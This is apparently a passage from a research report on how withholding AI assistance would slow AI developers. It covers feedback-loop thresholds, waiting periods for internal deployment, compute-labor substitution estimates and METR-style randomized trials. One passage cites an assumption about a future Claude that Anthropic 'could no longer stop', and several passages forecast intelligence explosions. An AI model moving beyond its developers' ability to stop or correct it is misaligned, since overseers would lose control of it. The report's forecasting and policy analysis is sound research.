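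The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate that a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. Gaining one point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, therefore takes algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient, and finding them takes about 15% more research. For progress to sustain itself, a model that is one point better has to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

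Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in a later survey. Cunningham and colleagues think that is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, compounded.

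The 9% is probably also too high because it treats a gain in people's own work as a gain in research as a whole. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain in staff speed is worth only about 5% per point. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

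The 15% threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list, but don't use, an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. Using that estimate in their condition roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%. A gain of 9% would then be enough for AI progress to sustain itself, so their finding that it does not yet do so depends heavily on which estimate is right.

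Below the threshold, the feedback loop widens the capability gap, but the lag still has a limit. With the loop at 9% and the threshold at 15%, each round of feedback is 0.6 times as large as the one before. If a restriction leaves a developer's algorithms 1% less efficient, its weaker models eventually reduce efficiency by another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, bringing the total loss to 2.5%. Above the threshold, each round is larger than the last, and the gap keeps growing.

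The loss compounds only when a developer uses the models it builds. If a company buys its AI from others, a slowdown in its own research doesn't make its tools worse. The leading laboratories are therefore the most exposed to compounding, but they also lose least when a competitor refuses them a model, because they have strong models of their own. Compounding matters most under a rule that makes laboratories withhold their best models from their own staff.

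Tadepalli models the loop in two parts. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. With a fixed number of chips and people, efficiency gains alone are eventually limited by the tasks that still need people, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks. Progress therefore accelerates indefinitely only if the return on both kinds of improvement is above 1. This means each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both the research that AI can supply and the ceiling set by human-only tasks.

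Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. This is compatible with the finding of Cunningham and colleagues because they asked whether AI helps enough now, while Tadepalli asked whether progress would eventually sustain itself if recent trends continued. The answer again depends on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest improvement produce a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

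In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research effort once AI does all the research. At those levels, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They also list obstacles that could prevent this, including scarce compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more.

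Newer evidence has led some forecasters to expect compounding sooner. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by forecasting full automation of AI research in 2027. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

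In that situation, the delay in months would understate what a developer had lost. With staff and chips fixed, a developer with k at 1.21 takes 1.21 times as long to reach every level of capability, so it needs fourteen and a half months to get where others get in twelve. If the pace of progress has risen tenfold by then, those two and a half months equal about two years of progress at today's speed.

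### Catching up and falling further behind

The lag formula assumes that each developer finds every idea for itself, but developers also read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and study each other's products. If everything the leaders learned became known within six months, no developer could stay much more than six months behind in algorithms, however much AI help it had lost. That would shorten the 7.5-month limit for a developer with no AI but make little difference to one only 2.5 months behind. The spread of ideas therefore helps the most restricted developers most, and it helps less as the leading companies become more secretive.

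Slowing the leader can also slow its followers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown in the United States would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. If a company refuses only direct help with AI development, others can still distill its models and steal its algorithms.

A lag shrinks again when access returns. If the developer in the example loses all AI help for a year and then gets it back, it is four months behind at the end of that year, six weeks behind a year later, and 17 days behind a year after that. The gap narrows because the lost effort becomes small compared with the effort everyone has added since. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which concerns limits on training compute, gives two conditions for a burst of catch-up progress. Someone has to reverse or evade the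 policy suddenly, and progress has to be able to return to roughly where it would have been. The second condition fails if compounding has already put the leaders too far ahead to catch.

Lost revenue can make a developer's lag longer. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. A developer whose product is weaker because it lacks AI help may earn less and so buy less compute. The link between revenue and compute is weak at present because investors, rather than customers, fund most of what AI companies spend. A denied developer that can still raise money from investors can keep buying chips.

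### How rivals respond

Withholding AI assistance may ease the race if it makes the leader feel safe enough to slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down without losing much because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, that compute can run more automated researchers and more experiments. A leader that accepted this argument would have less reason to protect a short lead in models.

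Withholding assistance may also intensify competition. A model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner if nobody else can use it, so withholding access raises the reward for building one first. Companies that lose access have a reason to spend more on their own coding models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges part of this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that a leading company can do more to pull others toward safe practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

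A proposal called internal model transparency would do the opposite of denial by requiring each laboratory to offer any model it uses internally to researchers at competing laboratories. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best data on scientific work. Today Anthropic could use its coding model to build a science model that beats DeepMind's. If DeepMind had the same coding model, it could combine it with its better data and build the better science model. Automating AI research would then give Anthropic no private advantage, so Anthropic and every other laboratory would have less reason to invest in that automation. This might slow frontier progress even if no one ordered a slowdown.

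The proposal would probably speed up the field at first, because lagging companies would become competitive again. Unlike Howard's plan, in which the leader gives up using its best model for frontier research, it takes nothing away from the leader. Any slowdown would have to come later, from companies choosing to invest less. But coding models earn a great deal from customers, so companies would have a reason to keep improving them even if competitors shared the research benefit. A regulator would also have to stop laboratories from serving rivals a weakened version or charging them absurd prices. The early acceleration looks much more certain than the later slowdown.

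### A waiting period for new models

Amodei proposes a different kind of limit, which would apply to every frontier company, including the leader. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage in full. After developing a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Meanwhile, according to *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Anthropic has committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

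During the wait, researchers still have the previous model. The rule works like the deployment lag described above, with a fallback that is always W days older than the best model. Let s be the strength of the feedback loop as a fraction of the threshold, so that 9% against 15% gives s = 0.6. Using models that are W days old puts progress s × W days behind. The next models then arrive late by that amount, which costs another s² × W days, and so on. The total is:

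delay = W × s / (1 − s)

With s at 0.6, waits of 14, 60 and 90 days eventually delay capabilities by 21, 90 and 135 days. If a better model adds only 5% per point, s is a third, and the delays are 7, 30 and 45 days. These are also new calculations from Cunningham and colleagues' numbers. They hold only when s is below the threshold of 1, and the delay grows without limit as s approaches it.

Published simulations, in which AI eventually automates its own development, give delays of a similar size. Lifland projects that a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day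 wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They explain that the delay is short because research continues using a model only slightly behind the best. Their result only weakly confirms Lifland's, since both use the AI Futures Project's takeoff model.

Häggström estimates that the 14-day wait would delay progress by 84 days in total. This was meant as a generous estimate, and it assumes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic could no longer stop, and that all progress halts during each wait. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half as long.

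The loss over time depends heavily on which models have to wait. In the projection, Lifland generously assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement. If it covers only large jumps in capability, a company could improve its models in many small steps and never trigger a wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a version that would compare each new checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) with the last model to complete its wait. Small gains would then add up until they triggered a new wait.

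That version lets a company keep training the model during the wait. If training were blocked too, better algorithms would accumulate unused, and the company could later apply them all at once. Delaying training also appears to achieve little while other research continues. In Lifland's model, holding back a pretraining run by six weeks causes a delay of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

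Limits on compute could slow progress much more than a waiting period. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that capping research on capabilities at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A cap slows research from the first day because the company has fewer chips for experiments. A waiting period slows progress little at first and more as AI takes over the research, which is why elifland and romeo would combine the two if it were politically feasible.

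## Statistical estimates of whether compute or labor is the bottleneck

The losses calculated so far depend on σ, which measures how easily labor can replace compute. In 2025 Forethought quoted Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on the AI industry, as saying it knew of "no good estimate of this key parameter". Economists have since tried to infer σ from what AI companies buy.

### What companies buy when chips get cheaper

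Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers' pay, and a company wants to do its research at the lowest cost. If σ is 2, the company will use four times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 1 it will use twice as much, and if σ is 0.5 about 1.4 times as much. With σ near 0 it will keep the old ratio. As a formula:

ln(E/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here E is the amount of experiment compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. In a plot of log(E/H) against log(w/r) for several companies and years, the slope of the fitted line is σ.

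Whitfill and Wu did this for DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Each observation is one company in one year. The paper reports 27 observations, although the years it lists add up to 25. The regression allows for lasting differences between companies, so it estimates σ from how each company changed over time.

Few of the inputs are direct measurements. The headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include operations and product staff. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rent on the chips each company was probably using. For experiment compute, they had only a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training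 compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year.

These data give an estimate of 2.58 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute per employee rose much faster than chip prices fell relative to wages, which implies that labor and compute are strong substitutes.

### Counting experiments instead of chips

This baseline model treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the models a company is building. But a researcher who wants to know whether an idea will work in the next frontier model may have to test it at close to that model's size, and frontier models have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu's alternative therefore replaces experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for:

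N = x × E/T

T is training compute, and x is the gain from extrapolating. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the final one, x is 1,000. The equation to estimate then has an extra term:

ln(E/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(T) + constant

The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Economic theory rules out a negative σ, so Whitfill and Wu read the result as roughly zero. In this model, adding researchers achieves almost nothing without more frontier-scale experiments.

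An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a laboratory increases its staff tenfold and its experiment compute a thousandfold. Compute per employee has risen a hundredfold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is 2. But if frontier training runs have also grown a thousandfold, an experiment at that scale costs a hundred times as much relative to wages, and the laboratory can run only as many of these experiments as before, despite having ten times the staff. Experiments per employee have fallen to a tenth in response to a hundredfold rise in their relative price, so σ is 0.5.

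Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Data or method | σ, baseline model | σ, frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the frontier-experiments model, but the baseline model is less stable. Calculating compute prices differently lowers its σ from 2.58 to just below 1, which would make labor and compute mild complements.

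Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the models. They argue that the baseline uses better data, but that if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ, and it does. Their assumption that experiment compute is a third of training compute weakens this test, because it puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so adding it could change σ even if the baseline were right. The assumption also makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company and year, which they acknowledge could make the frontier-experiments estimate "badly wrong".

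The baseline has a different weakness. Chips got cheaper over the same years in which companies decided, partly for other reasons, to train much larger models. The regression attributes all of that growth to cheaper chips, so it probably overstates σ. Using local wages to isolate price changes doesn't solve this if wages also rose steadily over the period.

### What each result would mean for a denied developer

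Changing σ from 1 to the baseline result of 2.58 makes very little difference to the earlier example. With σ at 1, a developer whose staff worked 2.83 times as fast with AI lost 34% of its overall pace when it lost all AI help, and 14% when it had a fallback model. With σ at 2.58 and the same weights, the losses are 38% and 17%.

If σ is near 0, the loss could range from zero to well above these figures, depending on whether the laboratory is short of chips or people. An estimate of σ alone is therefore not enough to predict the effect of withholding AI assistance.

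Whitfill and Wu hold the extrapolation factor x constant, which amounts to assuming that AI is no better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If AI help does improve those predictions, a laboratory that loses it gets fewer useful experiments from the same chips. If σ is near 0 and experiments are the scarce input, algorithmic progress would then fall by the same proportion as useful experiments.

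### Where the compute goes

Better figures now exist for how developers divide their compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, excluding the cost of serving customers. It estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced around that time, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost roughly $500 million in total. The remaining 90% went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch estimated the cost of the GPT-4.5 run by multiplying the probable number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly rent per chip.

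On this estimate, OpenAI's other research compute cost nine times as much as its final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute cost a third as much as training. The two figures may not conflict, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research", and its training budget may include many trial runs. Assuming a fixed ratio biases σ only if the true ratio changes over time, because an error of the same factor every year moves the fitted line up or down without changing its slope. OpenAI's ratio has probably changed since then. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025, yet the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

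*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) extended the comparison to two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had published accounts before selling shares in Hong Kong. It matched each company's reported spending with the estimated cost of training the models the company released about a quarter later. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because about 40% of its training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open language models.

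These shares show how much spending AI help with experiments could affect. They do not prove that compute is the bottleneck, because a company that finds chips good value will buy many of them whatever σ is. Denain and Wu point out that chips are used less fully during experiments than during final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. If AI shortens these interruptions, losing it would also reduce a laboratory's usable compute.

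A developer behind the frontier might avoid some experiments by copying methods the leaders have already tested. Denain and Wu reason that such a company should put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and a sample of three companies is too small to settle the question. Epoch AI notes that both Chinese developers still spend far more on experiments than on final runs. Copying has therefore not removed their need to experiment, and losing AI help with experiments could slow a follower too.

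### Earlier estimates and what replaced them

Spending can also provide the exponents for the Cobb-Douglas formula. When a company minimizes its costs, each input's exponent equals its share of spending.

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) gave computing power an exponent of 0.20 and labor 0.80 in their model of research output, because US research organizations paid about 80% of the value they produced to employees. These exponents explained why the numbers of AI papers and patents had doubled only every ten years while computing power doubled every two. Scores on AI benchmarks rose faster, doubling about every three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspected that AI's share of all computing had grown, which their data did not capture.

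For *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson collected the compute costs and performance of 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, and estimated each team's skill from its members' publication records. They concluded that research using deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would be about five times as capital-intensive as US research in science and engineering.

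Both estimates are now out of date for frontier developers, based on company accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. Of that, $4.1 billion went to compute for research and development, about $2.7 billion to compute for serving customers, and the remaining $2.9 billion to salaries and everything else. Even if all of the $2.9 billion went to research staff, labor would be only 41% of research spending, or 44% if a tenth of the research compute went to final runs and is excluded.

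With a labor exponent in that range, the developer in the example would lose 26% to 28% of its overall pace without AI, compared with 34% under Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and 46% under Douglas and Verstyuk's 0.80. The lower figures are uncertain too. If the reported spending excludes stock compensation, labor's true share is larger, and Whitfill and Wu assume that salaries make up only 40% of total pay at these companies. The method also assumes that a company has reached the cheapest mix of people and chips, which one expanding this quickly may not have done.

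This evidence doesn't measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. Douglas and Verstyuk's formula fixes σ at 1 by assumption, and one year of spending data isn't enough to tell how a company would respond to a change in prices.

### Gains that grow with scale

Labor can replace compute more easily if small experiments predict what will work in large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much the benefit of a better algorithm depends on the size of the training run. Training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and swapped individual components for alternatives, including older ones. They measured how much more compute each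 version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all the tested improvements together by less than a factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the networks that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend held up to the training budgets of 2023, the LSTM would have needed about 350 times as much. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the improvement that the researchers could explain.

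Part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress therefore requires no new ideas. A company that trains the same design with more compute each year gets further ahead of what an LSTM could have done. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this alone can look like algorithmic progress of 63% a year. The same series of models shows no progress when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Losing AI help would not slow this kind of gain as long as training runs kept growing. If such gains made up half of algorithmic progress, the developer in the example would lose 20% of its overall pace without AI, instead of 34%.

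Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would also make good algorithms harder to find, since some may look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale. One of their two main cases is the Transformer, which was already well ahead in tiny models. A researcher with few chips could have picked it out without knowing how large its advantage would become. Small experiments helped less with the other case, the balance between model size and data. The rule used before Chinchilla performs about as well as Chinchilla's at the scales researchers had tested, but worse in larger models. Later studies traced the mistake partly to small model sizes and partly to choices in the analysis, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. More careful work might have corrected those choices without more chips.

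Applying the results to frontier models requires a very long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. A modest error in the LSTM trend would also change the 350-fold figure considerably. The study stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. It supports the frontier-experiments model's premise that research needs bigger tests as models grow, but it does not show that σ is close to 0.

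### Data from before AI did the research

No later estimate of σ has replaced Whitfill and Wu's. In September 2026, they were among the economists who joined Cunningham in calling that result inconclusive. A month later, Tadepalli still cited it when suggesting that experiment compute might limit progress.

The four companies in the sample have also changed a lot. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly triple its 2025 budget. More importantly, Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research work before 2025, so labor in their data means human labor. They also tried leaving out 2024 in case AI had begun contributing by then. Their estimates describe how companies substituted between researchers and compute before they had AI labor that could be withheld.

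Unlike human labor, AI labor needs chips. A laboratory that stops using a model for research can use the chips that ran it for experiments, which offsets some of the loss. If the model had been using a tenth of the laboratory's research chips, experiment compute would rise by 11%, and the loss in the example would shrink from 34% to 32%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much compute companies use to run AI for research, so the real offset could be much larger or smaller.

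Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize", and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress, but they expect this to be expensive. They suggest a cheaper version that varies AI labor instead of human labor, which would come closer to measuring the effect of withholding AI assistance.

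Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. With Greenblatt's weights, doubling the researchers alone would multiply algorithmic progress by 1.46 if σ is 1 and by 1.38 if σ is 0.5, a difference too small for anyone to estimate reliably. But managers should be able to notice if σ is near 0 and compute is already scarce, because doubling the researchers would then add almost nothing.

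## Controlled experiments with and without AI assistance

A controlled experiment withholds AI on a small scale, so it can directly measure what people lose without it instead of inferring the loss from a production function. Researchers take a set of tasks and randomly choose whether AI is allowed or forbidden on each one. This makes the two groups of tasks about equally hard on average, so a difference in completion time that is too large to be chance comes from the AI.

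### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 developers between February and June 2025. The developers worked on large public software projects, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each job, whether the developer could use AI.

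The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. On the AI-allowed tasks they could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, AI could not inflate the results by producing longer code or splitting one job into several.

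Becker and colleagues measured the effect as:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts had predicted even larger time savings than the developers had, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

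Withholding AI from these developers would therefore have made them faster. Researchers often call the effect of AI access "uplift", but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing from expert developers on mature projects, and the models they tested are long out of date. But they also found that AI could slow people down while they believed it was making them faster, which is still a reason to be cautious about staff estimates of their own gains.

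### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on a wider range of projects, including newer and smaller ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again decided at random whether they could use AI. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Task time if AI is forbidden |
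|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 16% shorter |
| 10 of the same developers in the second | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 22% longer |
| 47 new developers in the second | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 4% longer |

The last column restates each result as the effect of withholding AI. If a task takes 82% as long with AI, it takes 1.22 times as long without it (1/0.82). Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so on these numbers alone, AI might have made no difference.

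METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, even though METR was paying them to do tasks of their own choosing. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

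Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most makes a trial understate how much forbidding AI slows developers. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and the other six to nine hours each. All ten take 62 hours with AI and 100 without, so forbidding AI makes the work take 61% longer. If the developer submits only the six tasks on which AI helps little, the trial would compare 54 hours with 60, and forbidding AI would appear to add only 11%. The result is biased in the same direction when the developers who rely most on AI don't take part.

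METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speedup for these developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also says the true speedup is likely larger than the raw data suggest. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some developers may have refused because of the lower pay as well as reluctance to work without AI. METR judged that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias, but expected the problem to grow as models improved.

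Other problems could bias the result either way. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some chose different kinds of tasks because they had AI, so the hours they saved may have been worth less than they seem. Others said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether AI was allowed. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

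A laboratory under a ban could not leave out its most AI-dependent work so easily, because it would have to do the twenty-hour jobs by hand or abandon them. The second trial therefore provides the weakest evidence about the work that withholding AI would slow most.

### A trial with machine-learning papers

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomized trial closer to AI research. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 published papers, some in machine learning and some in social science, by getting the paper's code to run on its data and checking whether it produced the published result. The machine-learning papers had won awards at major conferences, and nobody was assigned a paper they had read while helping to choose the sample.

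Each person attempted ten papers, five by hand and five with GPT-5.4 working as an agent, which writes and runs code without asking for approval at each step. In the manual sessions, people could search the web but could not use AI tools or AI search summaries. At least one person attempted each paper by hand, and at least one attempted it with the agent. The 50 sessions each had a three-hour limit.

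Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions ran into the time limit and none of the agent sessions did. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent did everything after a person started it. A researcher could have spent that time on something else, so comparing session lengths probably understates how much staff time the agent saved.

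All five participants said the agent helped set up the software environment in every session. They also credited it with running code in 23 sessions and finding the main scripts in 20. The agent and the people working by hand hit the same kind of obstacle on the same paper 39 times. The agent recovered better in 11 of those cases, the person did in six, and they tied in the other 22.

This is good evidence that losing AI slows some routine parts of machine-learning research, but not that it halves the speed of research. The participants already had a result to aim for and code meant to produce it, so they did not have to think of a new method or decide whether it was worth testing. All five knew what the study was measuring, and five people are too few to show whether the agent helped more with machine learning than with social science. Nadgir and colleagues also had no independently verified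 answers, so they could not tell whether people using the agent were right as often as those working by hand.

### AI agents against human experts

Another kind of experiment gives the same problem to people and to AI agents working alone. METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) did this with seven research-engineering problems, which included speeding up a kernel and using small training runs to predict good settings for a large one. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

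Wijk and colleagues compared AI agents with human experts given the same amount of time. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. These results suggest that losing AI would have mattered more for quick engineering than for problems that reward long effort, although the study did not test people and agents working together.

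Since then METR has used much longer tasks. It times people on each one and estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within weeks, the collection was nearly too easy again. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because so few harder tasks were left. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours.

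Someone who had to fall back from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.5 would thus have had a model with less than half the time horizon, but would not necessarily have worked at less than half the speed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

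The human times are also uncertain, and a systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, according to *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). The horizons' doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error would probably shift the horizons of a withheld model and its fallback in the same direction, so the gap between them is more reliable than either horizon alone.

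*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents METR's latest results. The update adds tasks that are more open-ended or take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

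Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. It works best when a computer can check the result, and is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. When Epoch AI looked for faster progress in AI capabilities, it found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

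METR (2026) also compared Claude Mythos 5.2 with Fable 5.1, an older model that developers denied access to Mythos 5.2 might fall back on. It judged from pre-release tests that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before publication. The comparison suggests that researchers who fell back to Fable 5.1 would lose meaningful help on work like training optimization, but METR did not measure how much longer the work would take.

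### From a clear task to a whole project

AI usually helps less on a real project than on a well-specified task, partly because the task is only a fraction of the project. Suppose a team without AI spends a fifth of its time reproducing earlier results, and AI makes that work 2.11 times as fast but helps with nothing else. The whole project then takes 0.8 + 0.2/2.11 = 0.895 of the time it takes without AI. Losing the AI would make the reproduction work take 111% longer but the whole project only 12% longer.

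The person who wrote a well-specified task has also already chosen a worthwhile question, collected the necessary files and decided what counts as success. In a project, researchers have to do all this themselves and may have to start again when their first idea fails. Their code also has to fit with their colleagues' code. METR reported in March that many AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench, a set of coding problems with automatic tests, would not be good enough to merge into the projects they were meant for.

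Becker and colleagues point to the same difference between artificial and real work. Two earlier experiments found that AI made programmers 56% and 21% faster on tasks made up by the researchers. In the first, programmers wrote a very simple web server, which is unlike most software work and probably resembles many examples in a model's training data. Developers working on their own projects were 19% slower with AI. The people and the tools also differed, so the type of task may explain only part of the difference in results.

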